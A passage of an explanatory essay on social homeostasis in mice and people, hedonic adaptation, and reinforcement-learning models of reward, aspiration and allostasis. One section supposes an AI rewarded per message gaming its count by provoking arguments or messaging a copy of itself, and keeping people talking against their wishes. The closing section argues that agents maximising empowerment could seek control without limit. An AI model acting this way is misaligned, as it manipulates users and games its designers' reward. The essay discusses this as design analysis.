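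None of these mechanisms requires a body, because the sodium reading can be a number in a program. But it matters where the program uses that number. In Uchida and colleagues' model, it affects the reward only after the agent drinks, so a depleted agent has to drink before it can learn to want salt. If the number instead affects the lever's value as soon as the lever appears, the agent can want salt the first time it runs short.

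## Is the need for company regulated like hunger?

Rats can recognise salt because their tongues have sodium detectors. The body has no obvious detector for company, and a day alone doesn't empty any of its stores. Even so, many researchers think social animals regulate contact with others much as they regulate energy or water, an idea called social homeostasis.

*Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (Cressy, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into a detector that senses contact, a control centre that compares it with a set point, and an effector that makes the animal approach or avoid others. A homeostatic need for company would therefore require a sensor, a signal that grows while the animal is alone, behaviour that corrects the shortage, and satiation. Liking company is not enough, because an animal could like it just as much after a week in a crowd as after a week alone,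 just as each point counted the same for the Atari program.

### Isolation and reunion in mice

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*. They used adult female mice, because males tend to fight or try to mate, and housed them alone for up to five days before returning them to their sisters for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting. The effect appeared within hours and stopped growing after five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over that time. Isolated mice were no more anxious than others and no more interested in objects, so general restlessness does not explain the extra interaction. All six strains showed the effect, but it was weak in some and very strong in one, FVB.

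Liu and colleagues then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus. One group, the isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone, went quiet soon after a companion arrived, and became active again when the companion left. Another group, the reunion neurons, did the reverse. Neither group responded to hunger or physical restraint. In FVB mice, longer isolation activated more isolation neurons, and more strongly.

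To test whether these neurons cause social behaviour, the researchers controlled them with light. Switching on the isolation neurons made mice seek contact even though they lived in a group. Doing this before a reunion also increased contact afterwards, and longer stimulation increased it more. Silencing the same neurons in isolated mice reduced their interest in company. Switching on the reunion neurons also made isolated mice less sociable, but did not affect mice that had not been isolated.

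About 80% of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons. Company can therefore reduce the need for company, much as a full gut quiets the hunger neurons. If so, silencing the reunion neurons during a reunion should have made the mice interact for longer, but it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that they missed some of the neurons or that the brain has another way of registering social satiety.

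Mice avoided places where the light switched on their isolation neurons and preferred places where it switched on their reunion neurons. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) had already found that stimulating a group of dopamine neurons made mice more sociable, but that the mice avoided the stimulation. This urge for company looks like the unpleasant drive that drive theorists had in mind, unlike the urge to eat that rats worked to switch on.

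But the unpleasantness may not be what makes the mice sociable. When Liu and colleagues stimulated only the isolation neurons' connection to the habenula, a region involved in negative emotion, the mice avoided the stimulation but did not seek more contact. Boosting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens just before a reunion did increase contact. These results are closer to Berridge's view that a need works mainly by making its object attractive.

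### Touch as the sensor

Liu and colleagues tested which sense tells a mouse that it has company.

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Restored sight to FVB mice, which normally go blind | Same contact on reunion |
| Separated mice for three days with a perforated divider that let sounds and smells through | About as much contact on reunion as after full isolation |
| Removed the ability to sense pheromones | Normal need and normal satiation |
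| Dulled touch with a drug just before reunion | Satiation took longer |
| Destroyed some types of touch neuron throughout life | Less contact on reunion |
| Let isolated mice run 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth | Less contact on reunion |
| Let isolated mice run 30 times through a bare tunnel | No change |

Hearing and smelling their sisters did almost nothing to satisfy the need for company in the mice behind the divider, but a cloth tunnel partly satisfied it in isolated mice. Running through the tunnel quieted more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons, though the researchers identified only 42 neurons in this test. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* describes a similar finding by Harlow, that infant monkeys separated from their mothers preferred a soft artificial mother to a wire one that gave milk.

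This is good evidence that the need has a bodily sensor, at least in FVB mice. C57 mice, another strain, showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. Like saccharin, the cloth provides the sensation without the benefit, but it reduced the need itself, whereas saccharin leaves a hungry rat short of energy. The brain seems to regulate a sign of company, which is usually reliable because a wild mouse rarely meets anything else that feels like another mouse.

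The mice that lacked some touch neurons throughout life sought less contact than normal mice did. This is harder to explain, because if touch turns off the need for company, they should have been permanently lonely and especially eager for contact. Liu and colleagues think that these mice were less sensitive to whether they were alone, so isolation produced a weaker drive. Contact may also have been less rewarding to them. Either way, an animal that has never had normal touch does not necessarily want company more because of it.

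Renewed company can also fail to satisfy the need for it. In *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) isolated adolescent male C57 mice for a week, which made them more eager for social contact. This increase persisted after about three weeks back in a group. Adult males isolated for a week showed no such increase. Isolation in adolescence may therefore change how the system that regulates the need for company develops, as well as creating a temporary shortage.

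### Ten hours without people, ten hours without food

Tomova and colleagues (2020) compared isolation with fasting in 40 healthy adults, none of them severely lonely. Each person spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without social media, email or fiction, and another day without food. After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average craving was 66 for company after isolation and 80 for food after fasting. The craving for company varied more from person to person.

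Each evening, participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers. The researchers focused on a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. Within it, the areas most sensitive to reward and novelty responded more to food pictures after fasting than after isolation, and more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting. People who reported more craving tended to have stronger midbrain responses.

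This study's evidence that the brain craves company as it craves food is weaker than summaries often suggest. In the midbrain region as a whole, the response to social pictures was not significantly higher after isolation than after fasting. Compared with an ordinary day, isolation did not significantly raise the response to social pictures, nor did fasting significantly raise the response to food pictures. A program that had learned to tell food from flowers in the midbrain activity of fasting people could also tell social pictures from flowers after isolation, but it was right only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did almost as well on an ordinary day. Hunger and isolation most clearly affected different parts of the striatum, which receives many of the midbrain's dopamine signals.

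Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, ran a similar comparison without a scanner. Thirty women each spent three eight-hour days alone in a comfortable room. One day included four meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family, another included only the meals, and another only the calls. Compared with the day that had both, missing meals raised hunger by 33 points on a 100-point scale, and missing calls raised loneliness by 13. After adjusting for how much the ratings varied, the effect of fasting was still almost twice as large. Yet both left people similarly tired and low in energy, which is surprising because isolation does not cut calories. Boredom explained only part of this.

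On the ordinary day, meals stopped hunger from rising, but calls only slowed the rise in loneliness. The desire for contact grew by about 1.5 points an hour with calls and 3.7 without them. So people, unlike the mice behind the divider, get some relief from contact without touch, though half an hour of calls every two hours was not enough to stop the need from growing.

Stijovic and colleagues then looked at 87 people during a COVID-19 lockdown, comparing days with and without conversation. People felt slightly lonelier on the days without conversation, but they wanted less contact, especially if they were sociable. This looks like the opposite of hunger, but the researchers did not assign which days people went without conversation, and some people may have avoided it because they did not feel like talking.

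Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts that an unmet need for company should make food less rewarding. The evidence is contradictory. Liu and colleagues' isolated mice lost weight, and stimulating the isolation neurons' connection to a region that controls appetite made mice eat less. But Hiyoshi, Matsushita and Watabe (2025) found in *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* that isolated male mice ate more than mice in groups. Mice use less energy keeping warm when they are together, so the isolated mice may have needed the extra food. Tomova's participants craved food less on the day alone than on an ordinary day, but they had been free to eat as much as they liked. According to *The developing adolescent brain*, a few hours of isolation made adolescents quicker to pursue rewards in general. Isolation may well make some other rewards more attractive,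 as if to compensate for the missing company.

Hiyoshi and colleagues also silenced the insula, the region through which a racing heart had its effect in Hsueh and colleagues' mice. Mice whose insula was silenced during three days of isolation showed no increased interest in company afterwards. Each group had only six mice, but the result suggests that the need for company uses some of the same circuits as signals from inside the body.

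### Where the comparison with hunger breaks down

Going without food for longer generally makes people more eager to eat, but long-term loneliness often makes them withdraw. Even among Tomova's fairly sociable participants, the lonelier ones craved company less after the day alone. In *The role of state feelings of loneliness in the situational regulation of social behaviour*, Reissmann, Stollberg and colleagues (2021) spent two weeks following 65 people recruited at a university. They found that loneliness could lead to either more or less contact later in the day, depending partly on how much contact the person had just had.

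Cressy and colleagues suggest that people withdraw after long isolation because their set point falls. They adapt to having little contact, and the old amount feels like too much. This may be true of people who come to enjoy solitude, but it explains loneliness poorly. If a person's set point had fallen to match the contact they have, there would be no shortage and they should feel fine.

Vitale and Smith (2022), in *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, describe a more convincing mechanism. Lonely people still want company, but they expect rejection, watch for signs of it, and enjoy pleasant encounters less. They may therefore avoid the company they want, much as Hsueh and colleagues' paced mice held back from water once pressing for it became risky. If so, they should seek more company when they fear rejection less, whereas people whose set point had fallen should stay content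 alone.

People can also be lonely in company. In *Quality over Quantity*, Peng and Roth (2025) asked 272 adults aged 55 and over what they were doing at four random moments a day for a week. Chronic loneliness was not significantly related to how often they were alone, how often they were socialising or how many people they were with. It was lower among people whose interactions felt close and higher among those whose interactions were stressful. Loneliness could make conversations feel more stressful, so this does not prove that better conversations would cure it. But it is hard to imagine a study finding that people's hunger was unrelated to how many calories they ate.

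Cressy and colleagues account for the quality of social contact by defining "social utility" as quality multiplied by quantity. Two conversations of quality 5 then count as much as ten of quality 1. This is a reasonable first guess, but there is no unit for quality, and ten dull conversations might leave a person lonelier than having none.

The right amount of contact also varies a great deal. Cressy and colleagues report that hunter-gatherer babies are touching an adult or an older child up to 90% of the time, compared with 18% in one Western sample. They think such differences shape the set point. In Matthews and colleagues' experiments, isolation changed the dopamine neurons more in mice that had lived with more companions. People need different amounts of food too, but a doctor can check whether someone is underfed without asking how much they want to eat. If a researcher infers a person's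 social set point from how much company they seek, the theory can explain any behaviour. Byrnes makes the same complaint about set points for beauty and laughter. The mouse experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers measured and controlled the neurons separately from the behaviour.

The most basic difference is that social need has no known equivalent of blood sugar. A starving animal is short of energy whether or not its brain registers the shortage. An isolated animal may be colder and more exposed to predators, but those are separate problems, and the isolation neurons responded to cloth, which gives no protection from predators. The 2023 draft of Liu and colleagues' paper, *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, suggests that some signalling molecule might accumulate during isolation. Even if researchers found it, it would probably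 be the brain's record of time spent alone, not a supply that the body was using up. The need for company would then be homeostatic, like hunger, but it would not correct a shortage in the body.

### Could an AI count messages instead?

If the brain only keeps a record of contact, software could keep one too. The simplest version would reward an AI for each message it received. But the AI would never be deprived, because its total could not fall, and it would never have enough. Giving the total a set point of 100 would not help much, because the AI would seek messages until it had received 100 and then never seek another.

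A closer imitation would let the record fade:

$$c_{t+1}=\lambda c_t+m_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the current level of contact, $m_t$ is the number of new messages, and λ is the fraction of the level that survives each step. Suppose λ is 0.9, the set point is 10, and the drive is the squared distance between the level and the set point. One message per step keeps the agent at 10. After ten steps of silence, the level falls to about 3.5 and the drive rises from 0 to about 42. Because the level cannot fall below zero, a shortage of messages can never raise the drive above 100, so the need levels off after long isolation, as it did in the mice. A burst of messages can restore in one step the contact lost over many steps. Deprivation and satiety therefore don't require a body.

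The sensor is a bigger problem, because a message count measures quantity, and Peng and Roth found that quantity barely predicted loneliness. A count is also much easier to fool than the sense of touch. An agent could raise it by provoking arguments, asking people to split their answers across several messages, or exchanging messages with a copy of itself. An engineer could weight each message by how friendly it was, but that would reward flattery and turn the need for contact into something more like a drive for approval.

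The agent also wouldn't get the benefits that company gives a mouse, such as warmth and protection. The signal would still work without them, as the cloth tunnel shows, but the engineer would have no independent way to tell whether the set point was right. Even for people, how much contact is enough and what kind is needed were still open questions in NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), a US government health centre's summary of Tomova's work.

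A set point would at least limit how much contact the agent sought. But below that limit, the agent would have a reason to keep people talking when they wanted to leave, because a need for company is only a need to have someone there. For the agent to take their wishes into account, the designer would have to include their condition in the reward.

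## Why satisfaction fades, and whether a fixed-reward learner is different

An agent with a set point for company stops seeking messages once it has received enough. But people who get what they wanted often start wanting something else. Someone who moves to a larger flat may be delighted for a few months, then stop noticing the extra space and start looking at houses with gardens.

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of pleasure or distress after a lasting change in circumstances. It differs from satiation, which ends a pursuit until the need returns. Once a person has adapted to a larger flat, it no longer feels like a gain, and that can start a new pursuit.

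Rewards can also wear off within minutes even when they meet no bodily need. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) discusses experiments in which laboratory animals worked to switch on a light but soon lost interest. With food, researchers can separate this habituation from fullness by offering a different food or introducing an unrelated distraction. Either can revive eating, even though neither removes the food already eaten. Tiring of a light, however, is very different from getting used to a new home.

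### Lottery prizes, cash and better houses

In the classic study, *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) compared 22 lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls and took less pleasure in ordinary events. This fitted the idea of a "hedonic treadmill", on which people chase happiness without getting any closer to it.

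The study is weak evidence. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a chapter on subjective well-being, points out that the prizes were modest, that the researchers saw each person only once, and that nobody replicated the result. The accident victims were less happy than the comparison group, though the gap was smaller than one might expect. Later retellings wrongly reported that there was no difference.

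Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, used German surveys that followed the same people over time, and found that winning made people more satisfied with their lives, especially if they won a lot. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)*, which summarises an earlier version, people with large prizes (about €31,500 on average) showed no gain for two years and then a gain of about 0.35 points in the third. On a hedonic treadmill, satisfaction would rise early and then fade, but with only 198 winners the delay may be noise.

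Experiments with cash seem to fit the idea of a hedonic treadmill better. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues studied a programme that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment was about 40% of the average participant's household income. Every component of well-being improved in the first year. By the second year the gains were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end the estimates were slightly negative.

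Adaptation may not explain all of this. For each dollar received, households earned about 28 cents less from other sources, and people may have worried as the payments neared their end. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that an early improvement in food security also faded. If people were again struggling to afford food, they had less reason to be satisfied. *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) reports that, in another trial, Black women in Georgia who received payments still had less mental distress than a comparison group after two years.

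In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) studied very poor families in Latin America who received better houses. Well-being had risen substantially after 16 months, but about eight months later 60% of the gain had gone. The researchers forecast, but did not observe, that the rest would disappear by 28 months. Yet the families stayed more satisfied with their housing, according to Replication Index. Germans who moved house also had a lasting rise in housing satisfaction, but almost no change in life satisfaction. Both groups still liked their homes, but they may not have thought about them when asked about life as a whole.

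### Losing a job, finding a partner

In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2007) used twenty years of German surveys to compare people's satisfaction before and after six events. If people adapt completely, an event five or more years in the past should have no remaining effect. The researchers could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. This does not prove that adaptation was complete. For example, the sample included only 123 men who lost a spouse, too few to rule out a modest lasting effect.

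The result for marriage also depends on the starting point, because many German couples live together for years before they marry. Replication Index cites evidence that people became happier when they moved in with a partner and happier still around the wedding, then returned to their level when living together, which was higher than when they were single. They had got used to being married but kept the happiness they gained from having a partner.

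Unemployment was the exception among the six events, although the published version of *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* limits this finding to men. *Unemployment Alters the Set-Point of Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years and found that people who lost their jobs recovered only partly. *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration* (Clark, 2006) found little habituation in three European surveys. But there is some evidence of habituation in *Scarring* (Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey, 1999), which found that unemployment hurt people less if they had been unemployed more in the past.

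Replication Index reports that satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and recovers when they find a job, mostly because of the income. After a long spell of unemployment, a new job does not make people happier than workers who never lost one, as we would expect it to if people judged their lives only against the recent past. Disability also often has lasting effects. People born with a mobility disability tend to be more satisfied than those who acquired one later in life, even decades afterward, which suggests that people compare their lives with ideals formed long before.

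Adaptation is common, but it is often incomplete and sometimes barely happens. Replication Index distinguishes two causes: emotions respond to change and fade when things stay the same, and people's standards rise as their circumstances improve. Researchers can study the two separately in a computer model.

### A reward measured against expectations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, distinguish the outcome that a designer wants from the reward that an agent learns from. The second, which can be called felt reward, has three parts:

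$$f_t=w_1r_t+w_2\,\bigl(r_t-Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)+w_3\,(r_t-\rho)$$

Here $r_t$ is the actual outcome, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the value the agent had learned to expect from its action, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level the designer chooses. The three weights, between 0 and 1, set how much each part matters. Dubey and colleagues treat felt reward as the agent's happiness at that moment, and acknowledge that this is very simple.

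Suppose only the expectation term counts, with a weight of 1. The agent does not look ahead, so γ is 0. It starts by expecting nothing and has a learning rate of 0.5, so each time it moves its expectation halfway towards what it just felt.

| Outcome | Expected before | Felt reward | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
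| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A steady outcome of 1 produces a feeling of 1 at first and 0.5 after that. Doubling the outcome raises the feeling to 1.5, and it then settles at 1. When the outcome drops back to 1, the feeling briefly falls to 0.

Adaptation here is only partial, because a steady outcome of 2 still feels twice as good as a steady outcome of 1. How much the feeling fades depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Dubey and colleagues used in their simulations, an agent that kept repeating the action would end up with a felt reward of about 0.01 for an outcome of 1.

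### Which agents learned faster

Dubey and colleagues tested their agents in simulated mazes where one square held food worth 1. They tried 1,330 combinations of weights along with many aspiration levels, and reported the best agent of each type. They scored the agents on actual outcomes, not felt reward.

| Maze | Outcome only | Outcome minus expectation | Outcome minus aspiration | Both subtractions |
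|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 squares, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 49 squares, agent lands on a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 49 squares, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 169 squares, agent lands on a random square after eating | low | low | 103 | 130 |

Lifetimes varied between mazes, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Aspiration helped in every maze. Expectation mattered less on its own, but adding it to aspiration improved scores when the food moved or was far away.

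Aspiration helps because it makes the agent explore. If the aspiration level is 0.95, an empty square gives a felt reward of −0.95. The square's value falls below zero while untried squares stay at zero, so the agent moves on to those. An agent that learns from the outcome alone values every empty square at zero and wanders at random until it finds the food.

Both subtractions also help an agent leave a place where the food has run out. In a four-square version, the value of staying at the food approaches 100 for an agent that learns from the outcome alone, and about 1 for an agent that uses both subtractions. When the food moves, the first agent takes much longer to unlearn the old location.

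The aspiration level has to suit the environment. If it is too low, an agent may settle for empty squares and never find the food. If it is too high, every option looks bad. In a version of the large maze that sent the agent back to the start after each meal, the start came to have such a low value that the agent began to avoid the food, taking three steps to reach it from the adjacent square instead of one. The expectation term prevented this, because an empty square is better than expected when the agent expects something terrible.

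Dubey and colleagues also gave agents a choice of ten options with random payouts. When the options were nearly equal, comparing them with an aspiration level lowered felt reward without improving the agents' choices. When payouts kept drifting, a fixed aspiration level did worse than none (about 30,900 against 32,200). A steadily rising level did best, at 34,600. The agent with the rising level is the closest to a person on the hedonic treadmill, because its felt reward kept falling even as it gained more.

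Learning quickly does not always require dissatisfaction. When the payouts were stable and the options clearly different, a standard algorithm that favours rarely tried options beat every agent with an aspiration level.

Optimistic starting values can also replace a fixed aspiration level. In a task that never ends, subtracting ρ from every reward lowers the value of every action by $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so an ordinary learner that starts by valuing every action at $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ will behave in the same way as one that subtracts ρ. With ρ at 0.9 and γ at 0.99, that starting value is 90. On first visiting an empty square, the agent that subtracts ρ corrects its estimate by an error of −0.9. The optimistic learner's error is the same, since 0 + 0.99 × 90 − 90 = −0.9. The algebra shows that a fixed aspiration level in an endless task can be reduced to optimistic starting values, although Dubey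 and colleagues report that comparison cannot be.

### Subtracting a baseline without changing the goal

A fixed-reward learner also compares outcomes with expectations, but it does so when it updates its estimates. Once the Atari program could predict a point perfectly, the gap between its old and new estimates was zero, so it learned nothing from the point. The reward for the point was still the same. This learner therefore adapts completely if happiness is like the gap, but not at all if happiness is like the reward.

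Other RL methods adjust the policy directly, and often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, before each adjustment. Suppose two actions give rewards of 100 and 101. Without a baseline, the learner strongly reinforces whichever action it tries, so it is slow to learn which is better. With a baseline of 100.5, it immediately makes the first action less likely and the second more likely.

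The baseline does not favour either action on average. If π(a) is the probability of action *a*, and ∇ is the change produced by adjusting the policy slightly, the baseline *b* contributes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,b\,\nabla\ln\pi(a)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=0$$

The probabilities of the learner's actions always add up to 1, so a baseline does not change the learner's goal as long as it does not depend on which action the learner takes. A good baseline also makes learning faster.

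### When a reference point changes the goal

Putting the reference point into the reward is riskier. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one way of doing so is safe. The designer gives every state a score, Φ (phi), and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each reward. This is reward shaping, which also appeared in Keramati and Gutkin's drive equation. Over an endless task with bounded scores, the additions cancel in pairs:

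$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change the state it started in, so every policy loses the same amount and the best one stays the best.

The same cancellation gives a surprising result for an agent that feels only improvements. Let its reward be $r_t-r_{t-1}$, so that it gets used to any outcome after a single step. Its discounted total is

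$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(r_t-r_{t-1})=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t-r_{-1}$$

where $r_{-1}$ is the outcome just before it started. As long as γ is below 1 and the agent keeps track of its last outcome, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that never adapts. Replication Index asks why people on a hedonic treadmill do not just get off. This agent has a good reason to keep going, because a steady outcome of 1 soon feels like 0, but giving it up would feel like −1.

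A fixed aspiration level doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, because it subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, but it can if the agent is able to stop. Suppose a job gives a reward of 0.5 per step for ten steps, quitting gives 0, and there is no discounting. The job is worth 5, so an ordinary agent takes it. With an aspiration level of 0.6, each step counts as −0.1 and the job is worth −1, so the agent quits.

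Dubey and colleagues' expectation term can change the goal even if the agent cannot quit. With a weight of 1 on expectation and 0 on the other terms, the values settle, in a predictable environment, where

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\tfrac{1}{2}r_t+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

Halving the discount factor makes the agent short-sighted, although halving every reward doesn't change its choices. If γ is 0.99, the agent behaves as if γ were 0.495. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in two steps, an ordinary learner waits, because it values the later reward at about 1.96. The agent with expectations values the later reward at only about 0.49, so it takes the 1 now. This may be why the best weight on expectation alone was 0.8 or 0.9 in the mazes where the agent could stay at the food, but only 0.1 or 0.2 where it repeatedly had to find its way back.

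### A limited signal

Dubey and colleagues propose that a moving reference point evolved because it helps animals learn. They also discuss an explanation from economics, associated with Luis Rayo and Gary Becker, in which happiness can vary only within a fixed range and people cannot tell very similar levels apart.

If a gauge with ten equal divisions has to show the value of meals from 0 to 1,000 calories, each division covers 100 calories, so meals of 520 and 560 calories look the same. For an animal that usually finds meals of 500 to 600 calories, a gauge that covers just that range is more useful, because each division covers only 10 calories. When food becomes richer, the range should move up, and a meal that used to be near the top will fall near the bottom.

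Engineers face a similar problem with artificial learners. For the Atari games, they could have adjusted the reward scale during training instead of counting every gain as 1.

Adaptation does not require a body. Dubey and colleagues' agents had no internal state to regulate, and the animals that tired of a light were not making up for a lack of light. The simulations show that a learner without a body can adapt and can benefit from doing so, though they do not show why people evolved to adapt. A fixed-reward learner's reward does not adapt because its designer did not build that in.

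A body may matter more in explaining what people don't get used to. An animal that got used to being short of air would die, so natural selection strongly favored animals that kept finding it unpleasant for as long as the shortage lasted. An engineer who gave an AI a moving reference point would have to decide which signals, if any, it should not apply to.

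## How bounded needs can lead to open-ended striving

A person who has just eaten, drunk and warmed up has met most of their bodily needs for the next few hours. Yet people keep gathering money, knowledge and power long after they have enough to live on. Fading satisfaction helps explain why they look for something new, but not why they build up reserves they may never use.

In *Predictive regulation and human design*, the neuroscientist Sterling (2018) asks why human "need" seems to grow without limit in a time of abundance. Sterling points out that wild animals tend not to overeat or to forage more than they have to. Present-day hunter-gatherers can feed themselves in relatively few hours a week and spend much of the remaining time on ceremonies, music and stories. Bounded needs therefore don't always lead to open-ended striving, but they can if an agent stores resources against a shortage,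 seeks control because control protects every need, or has set points that move.

### Regulation by prediction

All three depend on prediction. *Allostasis* (Sterling and Eyer, 1988) introduced the term for regulation that achieves stability through change. The brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts in advance, instead of waiting for an error and correcting it. For example, it changes the level of blood glucose before a game of tennis.

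In Sterling's account of high blood pressure, a brain that keeps predicting a need for high pressure will counteract treatment to lower it. When a drug removes fluid from the blood, the brain narrows the blood vessels. When a second drug relaxes the vessels, the heart pumps harder, so the doctor adds a third drug.

Sterling's later *Allostasis* (2012) argues that prediction makes errors smaller and rarer, and lets organs share resources so that each needs less in reserve. It also proposes that the anxiety caused by an unmet need persists, while the pleasure of meeting it is brief so that the animal is free to deal with the next need. This would keep an animal busy all day, but moving from one bounded need to another is different from wanting more and more of the same thing.

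Keramati and Gutkin apply their homeostatic theory to an experiment in which rats received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and the rats cooled markedly on the first day. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats became warmer than normal because they had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. After four sessions without alcohol this response had weakened, and the next dose again cooled them more.

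In the simulation, an agent notices the cue and either starts warming itself or does nothing. Alcohol follows an hour later. The agent values each choice by the discounted reduction in drive over the next 24 hours. Suppose drive is the square of the deviation in degrees, alcohol lowers temperature by 2 degrees, and the warming response raises it by 1. An agent that does nothing has a drive of 0 before the alcohol and 4 after it. An agent that warms itself is 1 degree too hot and then 1 degree too cold, so its drive is 1 both times. Warming brings more reward, so the agent learns to do it. If the alcohol never arrives, the agent stays 1 degree too hot, like the rats on the ninth day.

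In the theory of allostasis, anticipatory behaviour includes more than reflexes. Sterling's 2012 paper, for example, includes an animal that moves somewhere warmer before it cools. Keramati and Gutkin say that the theory includes only reflexes, such as shivering at a signal of cold, which makes the contrast with their own theory too sharp. Their theory implies that an animal could also learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when it notices the signal.

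Keramati and Gutkin describe allostasis as a process in which a predicted demand shifts the set point, and the resulting deviation drives behaviour directly. In their own model, the set point stays fixed and the animal learns which actions bring the most reward. Yoshida and colleagues note that an agent with fixed set points can look allostatic simply because it has learned to plan ahead, so behaviour alone may not show which mechanism produced it.

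Striving stays bounded when an animal plans for a known event. A rat that expects a particular dose of alcohol only has to warm itself by a particular amount. It is much harder to say how much preparation is enough when nobody knows how bad the event will be.

### Storing against a shortage of unknown length

Suppose a shortage will outlast *n* days' stores with probability $1/2^n$. Running out costs 1,000, and storing a day's food costs 1. The *n*th day's food lowers the chance of running out from $1/2^{n-1}$ to $1/2^n$, so it is worth

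$$1000\left(\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}-\frac{1}{2^n}\right)=\frac{1000}{2^n}$$

The ninth day's food is worth about 1.95, which is more than it costs to store. The tenth is worth about 0.98, which is less than it costs, so the agent does best to store 9 days' food. If storage costs a thousandth as much, it does best to store 19 days' food. Its daily food needs and stomach size are the same in both cases. Only the cost of storage limits how much it should store, so if storage were free, another day's food would always be worth having.

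Even so, making storage a thousand times cheaper only about doubles the store, because very long shortages are so unlikely in this example. The result changes if long shortages are more common. If the chance that a shortage outlasts *n* days' stores is $1/(n+1)$, the *n*th day's food is worth $1000/(n(n+1))$, which falls much more slowly as *n* grows.

| Chance that a shortage outlasts *n* days' stores | Best store if a day's food costs 1 to store | Best store if it costs 0.001 |
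|---|---|---|
| $1/2^n$ | 9 days | 19 days |
| $1/(n+1)$ | 31 days | 999 days |

How much a cautious agent hoards depends heavily on its beliefs about rare disasters. *The concept of allostasis in biology and biomedicine* (2003) describes stored energy as critical to lifetime reproductive success, and distinguishes the predictable changes animals face, such as the seasons, from unpredictable ones, such as storms.

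Hunter-gatherers also face uncertain shortages but do not gather food without end. This explanation could still hold if the drawbacks of gathering and storing extra food limit how much they collect. Fresh meat rots, and a group that moves camp has to carry whatever it has stored. Foraging also exposes an animal to predators, as Sterling notes. If these drawbacks are the reason, hunter-gatherers whose food keeps well should store more of it.

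Money is much easier to store than meat, and people can exchange it for almost anything they might run short of, so it is unsurprising that they save more than they expect to need. But billionaires who keep accumulating money must have some reason other than safety, because another million adds hardly any safety for someone who already has enough for a thousand lifetimes.

### Control that protects every need

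A store of food protects against hunger, while knowledge, allies and influence protect against dangers that the agent has not even thought of. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who see vulnerability as a source of care, conclude that mortal agents will maximise empowerment, meaning their influence over their own future states. The usual measure is

$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here *A* is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that follows *s*, the current state, and *I* is the information, in bits, that *A* gives about $S'$. The maximum is over all the probabilities $p(a)$ that the agent could assign to its available actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight rooms has 3 bits. If locked doors leave it only two, it has 1 bit. A dead agent stays in the same state, so it has 0 bits.

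An agent with more options has more ways to recover when something goes wrong, and empowerment has no set point. A need for food could therefore lead to an endless search for control.

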